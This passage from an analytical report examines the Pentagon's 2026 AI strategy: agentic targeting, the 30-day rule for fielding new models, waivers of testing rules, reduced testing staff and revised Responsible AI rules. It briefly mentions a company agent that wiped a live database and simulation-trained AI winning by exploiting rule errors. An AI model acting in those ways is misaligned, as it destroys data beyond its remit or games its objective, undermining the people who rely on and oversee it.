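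5. The agent compares the weapons within range and offers three options: fire a missile now, send an aircraft in twenty minutes, or wait until the truck leaves town. The commander chooses one of them or rejects them all.
6. A crew carries out the order.
7. An agent compares images from before and after the strike and drafts a damage report. An analyst judges whether the launcher is destroyed, and the commander decides whether to strike again.

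The department is clearest about the fifth and sixth steps, stating in its release that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It is less specific about the earlier steps, where the agents would do most of the filtering. If the agents examine 3,000 trucks and flag 30, the commander chooses among those 30. By reviewing them carefully, the commander can catch a harmless truck but won't find a launcher that the agents dismissed.

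Speed makes human checking harder. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) warns that people tend to defer to a system that presents articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. But if agents save the staff an hour of collecting information, the staff could spend part of that hour checking it. Whether they do will depend largely on how many targets the commander expects them to process in a day.

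There are also doubts about the agents. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. Sikka argued in July 2025 that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, the small unit of text it processes, and so must fail on tasks that need more computation than its tokens allow. This limit does constrain quick answers, but it is a weaker objection to agents, which can work through a problem at length and pass calculations to ordinary software. An agent that has to answer within seconds has less time to do so.

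Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, disagreed with Sikka about the agents' ability and worried more about supervision. Pashkov had seen such systems do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but also pointed to a company whose agent wiped a live database. Pashkov thinks the danger is a confident agent with no limits, no log and no person responsible for it. An intelligence security official in the department, who does not work on Agent Network, said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge. According to Defense One, governing all the agents "will be nearly impossible".

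According to the release, the network "will be subject to" tests during development and fielding, which suggests that both were still under way in June. Stanley nevertheless called it "warfighting AI at operational scale". The release does not back up that phrase by giving the number of users or agents, or by comparing how long targeting takes with and without the network.

### Ender's Foundry and Open Arsenal

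Ender's Foundry is a simulation project, presumably named after *Ender's Game*, Orson Scott Card's novel about a boy who trains for war in simulated battles. In its January release, the Department of War promised faster "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops" but did not explain either term. The terms most likely mean that developers would use simulated battles to improve their software, while troops would try out tactics in them and report what happened in real operations.

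The project is meant to address the limits of live exercises, which are expensive, happen only a few times a year, and may be watched by an adversary. A computer can run thousands of battles overnight, with AI playing both sides. But people have to write the simulation's rules and guess how the enemy will behave. An AI system can learn to win by exploiting errors in those rules, and the resulting tactic will fail in the field. Data from the Swarm Forge trials could help check the simulations, but the department has not described a link between the two projects or named the companies and units involved in this one.

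Open Arsenal starts from technical intelligence, which is knowledge of how foreign weapons and equipment work. For instance, analysts might take apart a captured drone and learn which radio frequencies it uses. The department wants to develop useful capabilities from such findings faster, "turning intel into weapons in hours, not years".

For software, that is plausible. Once analysts know the drone's frequencies, engineers could update a jammer the same day, or train a target-recognition system to identify the drone. A new missile would take longer because engineers must design it, manufacture it and check that it is safe to store and fire. AI can speed up the design, but it cannot reduce the whole process to hours. GovCIO paraphrased the aim as producing "kinetic weapons" (weapons that do physical damage), but the department's own wording does not go that far. The goal is ambitious but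 sensible if the department means software updates and small modifications, but not credible if it means new munitions.

### Project Grant

The official description of Project Grant is too vague to interpret with confidence. In a single sentence of its release, the Department of War promises to replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" and "interpretable results". Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making the likely consequences too severe. "Static postures" probably refers to forces that stay in fixed places, but "dynamic pressure" could mean unpredictable ship and aircraft movements, cyber operations, public messaging or economic measures.

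"Interpretable results" is just as unclear. It could mean that officials can see how an adversary responded to a move, or that they can understand why an AI model recommended it. GovCIO paraphrases it as "AI-driven results" and Potomac Officers Club as "data-driven results". The original mentions neither AI nor data, so each outlet seems to have guessed at the meaning.

The project belongs to the intelligence area, so it is plausibly a system that forecasts how a foreign government will react to an American move and then compares the forecast with what happens. Such a system would be valuable because officials often have to rely on judgment about what deters an opponent, but it would be very hard to test. If the opponent does nothing, American pressure may have worked, or the opponent may never have planned to act. Pressure can also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Outsiders can't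 say what a successful demonstration would look like without knowing which actions the project covers and how the department will measure success.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil gives the department's staff commercial AI models on a system approved for sensitive work. Staff can use it for tasks such as drafting reports, and since March they have been able to build their own agents with a Google tool called Agent Designer. In June the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for department policies, onto the platform.

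The service opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, a month before the strategy made it a pace-setting project. Hegseth announced the addition of Grok in January. According to a headline beside Edwards's June article, OpenAI would launch ChatGPT on the service in July. By August, Potomac Officers Club listed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Official descriptions of the security level can be misleading. The January release offered models at "Impact Level (IL-5) and above classification levels". Impact Level 5 is a security standard for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified information, so a service at that level cannot handle classified information. In May, Federal News Network reported that Gemini on GenAI.mil was available for unclassified data and that the department planned to add models at all classification levels. Mapes expected additional models within a few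 months. Kane and Chaudhry note that on 1 May the department went from one to eight frontier AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks, but this does not show that GenAI.mil itself was running on those networks.

The user figures come from Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in Michael's office. On 9 January 2026 he said that GenAI.mil had logged more than 800,000 unique users. By April the figure was over 1.2 million, or about 40 percent of the department's three million personnel, which is very rapid adoption for a service about four months old. About 800,000 people joined in the first month or so and about 400,000 in the following three, a slowdown one would expect once the keenest users had joined.

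A count of unique users includes everybody who has ever used the service, so someone who tried it once in December still counts in April. Neither of Glassman's figures shows how many people use the service each week or month, which the department would have to publish to measure regular use. All the military services except the Coast Guard have made GenAI.mil their default generative AI platform, and a task force is promoting it, so some of the growth probably reflects instructions from leadership.

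An unnamed Pentagon source told Breaking Defense that personnel had created more than 100,000 semi-autonomous agents within five weeks of getting Agent Designer, for tasks from analyzing images to drafting reports. That is about one agent for every twelve users, although enthusiasts may have built dozens each. The count is good evidence that people wanted to experiment, but it doesn't show how many of the agents still run or whether anyone relies on them.

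Glassman called GenAI.mil "game-changing" but published no figures for time saved, errors avoided or work improved. The lack of such figures matters more for GenAI.mil than for the other projects, because the strategy makes usage a basis for funding and this service generates usage figures easily. The department has shown that it can quickly give a very large workforce access to a commercial model, but the effect on that workforce's output is still unknown.

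### Enterprise Agents

Enterprise Agents is supposed to produce a "playbook" for building and deploying agents quickly and securely in the department's business operations. A supply office might want an agent that checks stock, finds a shortage and prepares an order. Before deploying the agent, the office has to know which databases it may read, whether it may place the order itself, who is responsible for its mistakes and how to shut it down. If every office settles these questions alone, each will spend months on the same approvals. A common playbook could save most of that time.

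Personnel were creating agents by the tens of thousands in the spring, without waiting for the playbook and while the department was still working out how to evaluate such systems. Malpass said in April that the test and evaluation team had been "working tirelessly on how to evaluate" the safety, trust and reliability of workflows that use AI. Most office agents are probably harmless, and an agent that summarizes meeting notes does not need months of tests. But some will handle payments, personnel files or supply orders. For those, the department will have to use the playbook to correct existing habits as well as guide new projects.

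Enterprise Agents should be one of the easier projects to judge, because a finished playbook would be easy to recognize and the department could publish most of it without revealing military secrets.

### The July deadline

Hegseth required initial demonstrations of the projects by 9 July 2026, six months after he signed the strategy. Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that the department had "missed its own deadline" and had made no statements about the projects' status. Their sentence on the missed deadline cites no source, and both claims are too broad.

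The department's June release announced the launch of Agent Network, named the commands and companies involved and described the project's purpose. In May, Mapes had described GenAI.mil as already rolled out. GenAI.mil had been in use for seven months by the demonstration deadline. Swarm Forge's Crucible 2 event was scheduled to end about two weeks before the deadline, and Lockheed Martin's account indicates that it took place in June. Swarm Forge therefore seems to have met the deadline, although that evidence comes from a participant, not the department.

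Kane and Chaudhry's complaint is stronger if it is about proof. They expected the demonstrations to show small teams competing and improving their technology quickly in near-operational settings. A Crucible is designed to do that, but without results, outsiders cannot tell whether it did. The Agent Network release announces a launch but reports no demonstration. No demonstration before the deadline is publicly known for Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal, Project Grant or Enterprise Agents.

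That does not prove those four projects missed it. The memorandum asked for demonstrations to the units that would use the results, not to the public. Two of the four are intelligence projects, which the department would have good reason to keep quiet. Still, it could publish the date of each project's first demonstration without revealing how the projects work. It released video of the exploding tanks in January, so secrecy does not very convincingly explain why it has said so little about June.

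GenAI.mil and the January swarm demonstration both came before Hegseth signed the memorandum, so neither is evidence that it made the department faster. Crucible 2 is better evidence. Companies had until 17 April to submit proposals, the CDAO announced its choices on 2 June, and the trial was due to start on 22 June. That schedule allowed nine and a half weeks from the proposal deadline to a field trial, which is quick for a large military bureaucracy. Under the project's 90-day goal, a swarm package validated at that trial should have been ready for an operational unit by late September. The department has not said publicly whether any was.

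## How are new models to be fielded within 30 days, and can they be tested in time?

Hegseth told the CDAO to set up "a delivery and integration cadence" with AI vendors so that the department can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. He also made 30-day deployment a primary criterion for buying models, so a slow company could lose a contract even if its model is better. Trump repeated the one-month target in a presidential memorandum in June 2026.

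The arrangement must "enable" deployment within 30 days, so the CDAO must be able to field a new model that quickly but doesn't have to field every one. Hegseth did not specify how many people must have access to a model before it counts as deployed, and he did not set different deadlines for an office chatbot and for software that helps choose targets. The 30 days start at public release, so testers get more time if a vendor gives the department early access.

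Hegseth's reason in the Department of War memorandum is that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". If a vendor releases a new model every two months, a year of approvals leaves troops six releases behind, while a 30-day wait gives them the newest model about half the time. Anyone with an account, including an adversary, can use the newest model from the day it is released. Hegseth also argues that models are becoming "more robust" as well as smarter. If so, keeping an old model while testers examine its replacement also carries a safety risk, because the old one may have faults that the vendor has already fixed.

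### What has to happen in 30 days

The first step is to move the model into a government cloud. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a defense official as saying that sensitive unclassified information cannot go into a commercial model, so engineers have to build a separate version. A former official who took part in such work called it "arduous". The department has to find the computing power, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it.

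The model also needs an authorization to operate, in which an official formally accepts the security risk. According to the former official, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. In 2025 the Department of Defense published a guide to adapting its standard risk process to AI. The guide covers monitoring and disposal as well as acquisition, so security work continues after deployment.

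A secure model can still give wrong answers, so testers also have to establish whether it does each job well enough. A model that summarizes policy documents well might still misread fuel tables. For each use, testers need realistic tasks, correct answers to compare against, and an agreed limit on errors. Experts may take weeks to prepare these the first time, but testers can reuse most of the material when the next model arrives.

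The next step is integrating the model with the department's databases and software, and with whatever staff have built on its predecessor. By the spring, GenAI.mil users had created more than 100,000 agents. A new model may interpret the same instructions differently, so an agent that used to fill in a form correctly could start leaving out a field. The department can keep the old model running while owners check their agents, but then it has more versions to secure.

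Users also have to learn what the new model does badly. The Department of War offered free training to all employees when GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported that a year later an official body was still working on "very basic" requirements for AI training. Nobody can assume that all of the more than one million users know when to double-check an answer, even though people can learn a chatbot by using it.

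The two newest services on GenAI.mil took far longer than 30 days to arrive. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that the company was bringing its model to the platform. In June, one of its officials expected the launch in early July. Staff got access on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Grok went live the same day, 231 days after Hegseth promised it at Starbase.

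ChatGPT also arrived on the Pentagon's portal without OpenAI's latest model. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work, who said that the service offered GPT-5.4 Terra and that the company's latest frontier model, GPT-5.6 Terra, would come "soon". This missed the 30-day target only if OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Terra more than 30 days earlier.

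These delays are weak evidence of how quickly the department can field models from now on. Both companies were new to the platform, and much of the work, such as building the separate environment, should not need repeating for every model. The time it takes to replace one version with the next is a better test of Hegseth's rule. Published accounts also don't break the seven months down by step, so it is unclear whether security checks, engineering, contract talks or something else took most of the time. Removing approvals would speed up fielding only if approvals caused the delay.

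### Sharing security approvals

Hegseth's main remedy for slow security approvals is reciprocity, in which one office accepts an authorization that another has already granted. Without it, the Army might repeat work that the Air Force finished a month earlier on the same model in the same cloud.

In a hypothetical case, the Air Force authorizes a model and keeps records of what testers scanned, which weaknesses they found and how engineers fixed them. An Army official reads those records and checks that the Army will run the same version with the same settings. If so, the official accepts the earlier findings and examines only the differences, such as a connection to an Army maintenance database. This could shorten the review from several months to days.

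Reciprocity saves less time when a unit changes a lot, and a new model is a change. If the Air Force approved version 5.4, its file will still describe the cloud correctly when version 5.6 arrives, but someone has to review the new model. Reciprocity also spreads mistakes, because every office that relies on the first review inherits any weakness the first reviewers missed. It therefore makes sense to spend some of the saved time on a more thorough first review.

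Reciprocity helps even less with mission testing. The Army can accept that a model is secure because the Air Force checked, but that check doesn't show whether the model can interpret Army maintenance records. Hegseth told the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer to arrange rapid reciprocity "on behalf of pace-pushing leaders", but set no deadline and no limit on the age of the evidence.

### The Barrier Removal Board

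Where rules cannot be shortened this way, Under Secretary Michael's monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive "non-statutory requirements". Hegseth did not list the board's members in the memorandum. In *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a legal analysis for contractors, Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026) note that Hegseth, in his Starbase speech, made the Deputy Secretary responsible for resolving problems the board cannot.

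A requirement is statutory if it comes from an act of Congress. The department also writes many of its own rules in instructions, manuals and memoranda, which its leaders can generally change or suspend. Presidential orders and government-wide purchasing regulations are not statutes either, but Hegseth could only give the board powers that he had himself, so it presumably has to follow any procedures for exceptions in those rules.

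The table applies this distinction to requirements that could delay a new model. The table is an interpretation because no charter for the board is publicly known.

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems | Department manual of December 2024 | Yes, except where a statute requires the same thing |
| Steps in the security authorization process | Department instruction | Many of them, but federal law still requires agencies to protect their systems |
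| Human review of certain AI-written code | Department instruction of September 2026 | Yes |
| Independent oversight of operational tests for major weapon programs | Statute | No |
| Frameworks for AI security and ethical principles | Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 | No |
| A vendor's existing contract terms | Contract | No, because the vendor has to agree |

The manual in the first row, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), contains the department's own procedures for testing whether AI works in realistic combat conditions. The board could waive parts of it without asking Congress. The fifth row comes from Lee and colleagues, who expect the department to carry out those statutory duties in a way that "favors speed and fewer constraints on use". If they are right, officials could weaken a requirement that the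 board has no power to remove.

There is a good argument for such a board. Large bureaucracies collect rules that duplicate each other or were written for older technology, and a program manager usually has no power to set them aside. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize much of the strategy, think the barriers the Pentagon removed over the previous 18 months were "long overdue for removal". They object that the department has not built up the staff and facilities to evaluate what now gets through.

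Michael's position is a weakness in the design because he supervises the CDAO, which has to field models quickly, and he also set up the board that can excuse it from the rules. Hegseth did not require the board to consult an independent tester, record its reasons or publish its decisions. No individual waiver is publicly known, so the board may have granted few, or granted many and kept them internal. Even a monthly count of waivers, sorted into paperwork, security and testing, would help Congress tell whether the board is removing duplicate forms or waiving tests.

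### The state of the testing workforce

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the department's independent check on weapons. Operational tests show whether a system works for ordinary troops in realistic conditions, where it can perform very differently than it does for its developers. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of scandals, including the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The director reports to the Secretary and to Congress.

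Hegseth cut the office in May 2025, more than seven months before he signed the AI strategy. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he expected to save $300 million a year by removing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The office had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, and his order left it with 30. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) indicates that it had partly recovered, to 45 authorized positions, by January 2026. The cyber assessment program regained nearly all of its positions and had nine, compared with ten before the cuts. The land warfare team was cut from 19 positions to four, then rose to five.

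The office also oversees fewer programs, 173 in fiscal year 2025 compared with 265 the year before. Some programs had merged or ended, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO acknowledged that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but found that it reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

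Rapid programs get the least attention from the Pentagon's testing office. It oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a faster acquisition route called the middle tier, according to a GAO finding cited in a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent to Hegseth on 12 August (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Staff at the testing office worried that the military services could choose this route to avoid some tests. Warren and Norcross are Democrats who oppose the cuts, but the figures come from GAO.

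Outsiders can also see less of what the office finds. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Warren and Norcross date the removal to 31 July or earlier. Some details of weapon tests have to stay secret, but the annual reports it removed were unclassified versions that it had already released.

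The office mainly oversees weapon programs, so these cuts do not directly slow the approval of a chatbot for administrative work. They matter more once a commercial model becomes part of a targeting or command system. The CDAO has its own test team, which in April was still working out how to evaluate workflows that use AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that a separate office for Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February. The department has set a faster schedule for new models while having fewer independent testers than it had in early 2025.

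### An illustration: 48 models a year

The numbers in this rough estimate of the work are assumptions, except for the number of vendors the department has authorized for its most highly classified networks, which is eight.

If each of the eight vendors releases six models a year, the department has 48 new models to consider, with about four inside their 30-day window at any time. Suppose the department uses these models for 40 different purposes, roughly a tenth of the 378 AI use cases it had reported by February. Testing every model for every purpose would take 1,920 evaluations a year. If each evaluation took the full 30 days, nearly 160 would be under way on an average day.

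Whether that is feasible depends mostly on how long an evaluation takes. If testers have ready-made tasks and software that scores most of the answers, one person might finish an evaluation in three working days. With each tester working 220 days a year, the department would need about 26 testers. If each evaluation takes 15 days, because experts have to read the answers or run an exercise with troops, the department would need about 131 testers. The operational test office has 45 civilian positions for all the programs on its list, and its staff oversee tests that other organizations run.

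The department can reduce the testing work considerably. It could test only the two or three models most likely to suit each purpose, or skip a release that offers little improvement. It could also ask vendors for their own test results and check a sample of them. It could do all this without giving up the 30-day target for the most important models. But the department has to build the tasks and scoring tools beforehand, and the people who know enough about logistics or targeting to write good test questions already have other jobs.

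The illustration also leaves out how models interact. A planning agent might use one company's model to search documents and another's to write the plan. Changing either model could cause a fault that neither shows alone, so testers would also have to test the two together.

### Models that change and people who trust them

The department's older AI systems usually do one job and stay the same after approval. A program that recognizes vehicles in photographs can go through one long test, and the result remains useful until the program or its targets change. General-purpose models do many jobs, and vendors keep changing them. Kane and Chaudhry conclude, convincingly, that "test now, deploy forever" no longer works.

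Kane and Chaudhry argue that these models are unreliable, citing HalluLens, a benchmark that measures how often models make things up. Models did so on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, some invented an answer up to 94 percent of the time. But HalluLens comes from a 2025 paper that tested older models, so these are not error rates for the models the department was fielding in late 2026. The Gemini service on GenAI.mil can also check its answers against Google Search. The Department of War says this "dramatically" reduces the risk of made-up answers. That is plausible for public facts, but a web search won't help with a question about a unit's own fuel stocks.

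The criticism can still apply at much lower error rates, because an average doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose a model is right 98 percent of the time overall but wrong on a third of the questions that involve converting map coordinates. Someone who uses it to draft letters may never notice, but an artillery planner would run into the errors constantly and could not have predicted them from the overall score. This is the main reason to test each use separately.

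Fluent writing makes such errors harder to catch because it strengthens automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to machines. A human assistant's hesitation or clumsy explanation can be a clue that something is wrong, but a language model can write a false statement in the same confident style as a true one.

A better model does not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes mistakes in 20 percent of its reports. Analysts know this, read carefully and catch nine mistakes in ten, so 2 percent of reports go out with an error. A new model makes mistakes in only 4 percent of its reports, but after weeks of good reports the analysts relax and catch just four mistakes in ten, so 2.4 percent go out with an error. Slightly more reports go out with errors, even though the new model makes mistakes one-fifth as often. Real analysts might stay more alert,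 but the department can only find out by testing people and models together.

Frequent replacement adds to the difficulty because users' experience with one model can mislead them about the next. People who use a tool for months learn its weak points, such as a tendency to confuse two similar aircraft, but a new model may fix that fault and introduce another. A short notice with each update, listing what testers found the model now does better and worse, would help and take little effort.

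Kane and Chaudhry also warn of the opposite reaction, in which operators who don't know how a model fails stop trusting it and work around it. The department would then gain nothing from meeting its deadline. The rapid growth of GenAI.mil suggests that this is not yet a serious problem for office work. It is more likely where a single bad answer could get people killed.

### Testing in the field

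Hegseth's answer to the shortage of time is "continuous field experimentation". The department gives operators a tool, collects their feedback "within days not years", and pushes out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, a long test before fielding gives a false sense of security, because testers have to guess how troops will use the tool and the vendor has replaced the model by the time they finish.

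Much of this agrees with independent advice. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, urging the department to involve testers early, test repeatedly as a system develops and keep collecting feedback from users. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had not yet addressed any of the 13. GAO's advice supports testing more often, but with professional testers involved throughout, so it is not evidence that user feedback can replace them.

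The value of field testing also depends on the task. A fault that occurs once in a thousand uses has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in a 200-use trial. If 1.2 million people each asked GenAI.mil one question, the same fault would occur about 1,200 times. Mass use is therefore very good at exposing rare faults, provided that users recognize them and can easily report them. Most mistakes in a draft email also do little harm before someone fixes them.

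Targeting has none of these advantages. The model is used less often, an error can kill people, and no one files a report about a launcher that the model failed to flag. An enemy that finds a way to fool the model may also wait for a real battle to use it. Before anyone relies on the model, testers need to plant known targets and decoys in trials and count what it misses. Feedback from the field can later reveal what the trials left out.

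The 30-day target is reasonable for office tools and much harder to defend for targeting. Officials seem to accept some of this distinction. OpenAI and Pentagon representatives told Nextgov that they don't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and that the department is testing other tools for that. But Hegseth's rule covers new models generally, and the buying criterion gives vendors the same incentive for office tools and targeting.

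The department has since written more careful rules for one common use, programming. On 31 August, the day ChatGPT and Grok arrived on GenAI.mil, Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies signed a 37-page instruction on software, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). It took effect on 8 September. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, describes the main requirements for AI:

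- Developers must treat AI-written code as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews and security tests as code that people write.
- A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety.
- Development teams remain fully accountable for the code, whichever tool produced it.
- Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used.
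- Staff may not put non-public code into AI services that the department has not approved.

This approach suits frequent model releases because developers check the code itself, so they can switch to a better model without first proving that it never makes mistakes. If someone later discovers that a version wrote insecure code, the records should help teams find the affected programs. But review takes time, since an AI tool can write code much faster than people can read it, and a tired reviewer may approve a long change that looks tidy.

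For AI-enabled capabilities in general, Davies also required each component of the department to determine the risks of a particular use, verify before deployment that the system performs well enough, and monitor it while it operates. Hegseth's 30-day rule does not include these steps. Together, the two orders would let the department deploy quickly and still test each use, if the components have enough testers. But the instruction is department policy, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could waive the test when time runs short.

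## What happened to the Pentagon's Responsible AI rules?

Before January 2026, the department would have described steps like those in Davies's instruction as Responsible AI. Hegseth gave the term a much narrower meaning in the memorandum but did not repeal the older rules, and no later repeal is publicly known. The rules appear to remain department policy, although the office supporting them had only three people in February 2026.

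### The old definition and the new one

According to GAO, Responsible AI was the department's approach to designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with its five ethical principles, so that people could trust the systems. It covered every kind of AI, including software that recognizes vehicles in photographs.

Hegseth's version of the Responsible AI rules takes up one paragraph of the Department of War memorandum, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and he requires models without usage policies that may limit lawful military work. Lopez quotes him as saying at Starbase that Responsible AI now means "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

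| | 2020 principles and 2022 Pathway | Hegseth's definition, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every kind of AI, from design to use | Mainly the models the department buys |
| Accuracy | Testers check safety and effectiveness within defined uses | Models give objectively truthful answers |
| Bias | Staff take deliberate steps to limit unintended bias | No ideological tuning that interferes with truthful answers |
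| Law | Use follows lawful and ethical principles | Use is secure and lawful |
| Human responsibility | People exercise judgment and remain answerable | No mention |
| Understanding | Staff can audit methods and data | No mention |
| Switching off | People can detect unintended behavior and stop the system | No mention |
| Vendors' usage limits | Not among the principles | No limits on lawful military work |

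The older definition mostly sets duties for the department's own staff, while Hegseth's mostly sets conditions for vendors' products. If a truthful model connected to a supply system orders ten thousand of the wrong part, staff still need to know who is responsible and how to stop it. Hegseth's definition would leave those questions unanswered if it completely replaced the older one.

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then tune it with further examples and ratings so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. Every commercial chatbot is tuned this way, so Hegseth can't have meant to ban all tuning. His rule covers tuning that is ideological and also makes answers less truthful. It would exclude a model that changed casualty figures to favor one side of a war, but probably not one that declines to give its opinion on abortion.

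### How the department could measure objectivity

Hegseth gave the CDAO until 9 April 2026 to set benchmarks for model objectivity. None are publicly known. The CDAO may have internal ones, and it would have good reason to keep most of the questions secret, since vendors could train their models on the answers. But it could publish the method and a few sample questions without that risk.

The White House has defined the goal more fully. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes both. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not intentionally build partisan judgments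 into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Hegseth's rule has no exception for judgments the vendor discloses.

Truthfulness is the easier principle to test. Testers can ask a model a few thousand questions with settled answers, and should count right, wrong and declined answers separately. Suppose one model gets 75 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, while another gets 70 right and declines 30. The first has the higher accuracy score, but an intelligence analyst might well prefer the second, which gave no wrong answers.

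Testers can check how a model handles uncertainty by asking it for probabilities and comparing them with the facts. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the model gave and o is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. If a bridge has collapsed, a model that gives a 90 percent probability that it is intact scores 0.81 on that question, while one that gives 60 percent scores 0.36.

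Testers can check a model's political neutrality with paired prompts that are identical except for the political side. They might ask for a summary of the case for a Republican's defense budget, then for a Democrat's. If the model refuses six requests in a hundred for one party and one in a hundred for the other, the testers need to explain the gap. Judging whether the summaries are fair is harder because people of different politics will disagree. The testers would need raters from several political camps and a rule for handling disagreements.

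None of these tests shows that ideological tuning caused an error, which is what Hegseth's rule is about. To show that, testers would have to ask the model the same questions before and after tuning. Usually only the vendor has the earlier version, and tuning changes many things at once.

Objectivity is also hard to define for military questions. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who asked what it means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". Testers can partly answer this for intentions by collecting a model's forecasts of what a foreign army will do and scoring them afterwards, although this takes months and some intentions never become known.

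Targeting priorities, such as whether to strike a fuel depot or a radar first, depend mostly on what the commander wants to achieve, not on matters of fact. Testers can still check whether the model has its facts right about both targets, and whether its ranking stays the same when they change something irrelevant, such as the order in which the prompt lists the targets.

The CDAO can't simply borrow such tests from industry. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a simple search of research preprints found that only about 2 percent of benchmark studies concerned defense, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks or biosecurity. CSIS also noted that the CDAO's detailed test guidelines lack an active repository of benchmarks.

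Some of the testing software may be on its way. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes a Defense Innovation Unit solicitation for an "evaluation harness", software that runs tests on models and measures the results. The department wants it to cover AI agents and deliberate attempts to make a model fail. Such a harness could run an objectivity benchmark, but experts would still have to write the benchmark.

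### Documents instead of scores

For now, the government relies heavily on what vendors disclose. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget director in December 2025, told agencies how to apply Trump's order. Vendors have to supply information such as their usage policy, evaluation results and model cards (short descriptions of how a model works and what it is for), as well as a channel for user feedback, according to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*.

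In March, Hickok (2026) objected that this lets vendors evaluate themselves and leaves existing contracts with little scrutiny. Vendors know their models best, but they also want to sell them. An agency could check their results fairly cheaply by rerunning a sample of each vendor's tests.

The budget office's rules also exclude national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, which leaves out many of the systems that matter most to the military. Hegseth's objectivity rule has no such exclusion, so it would cover a model that helps choose targets as well as one that drafts letters.

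Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies. On 20 October John Tenaglia, who oversees the department's contracting policy, sent its buyers templates. One helps an office decide what information it needs about a model, and the others supply wording for solicitations and contracts. Tenaglia said compliance with the White House directives was mandatory but let each component adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase.

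As Harper describes them, the templates list the documents vendors should provide but do not set a minimum score. Tenaglia's guidance also acknowledges that a vendor further from the original developer will usually have less information to offer. This applies to contractors that build another company's model into their own products, the way much commercial AI reaches the military.

Companies have also objected to similar language in civilian government contracting. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms with major objections to a contract clause from the General Services Administration, the civilian government's main purchasing agency. Their complaints included the "unbiased AI principles."

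Hegseth used the phrase "a primary procurement criterion" for both objectivity and fielding new models within 30 days. The memorandum has no rule for which comes first if the newest model scores worse on objectivity than the one it would replace, so the department's buyers have to decide.

### What remains in force

The department's 2023 strategy explicitly replaced its 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy, as GAO noted in following up an earlier audit. Hegseth did not say he was replacing the ethical principles or the Pathway. He only ordered the department to bring existing guidance into line with the memorandum, without giving a date.

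| Document | Status publicly known by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI strategy of 2018 | Superseded in 2023 |
| Five AI Ethical Principles of 2020 | Standing, though Hegseth dismissed "equitable" AI in a speech |
| Responsible AI memorandum of 2021 | Standing |
| Responsible AI Pathway of 2022 | Standing, with 35 of 64 lines of effort complete in April 2026 |
| Data and AI adoption strategy of 2023 | Standing alongside the 2026 strategy |

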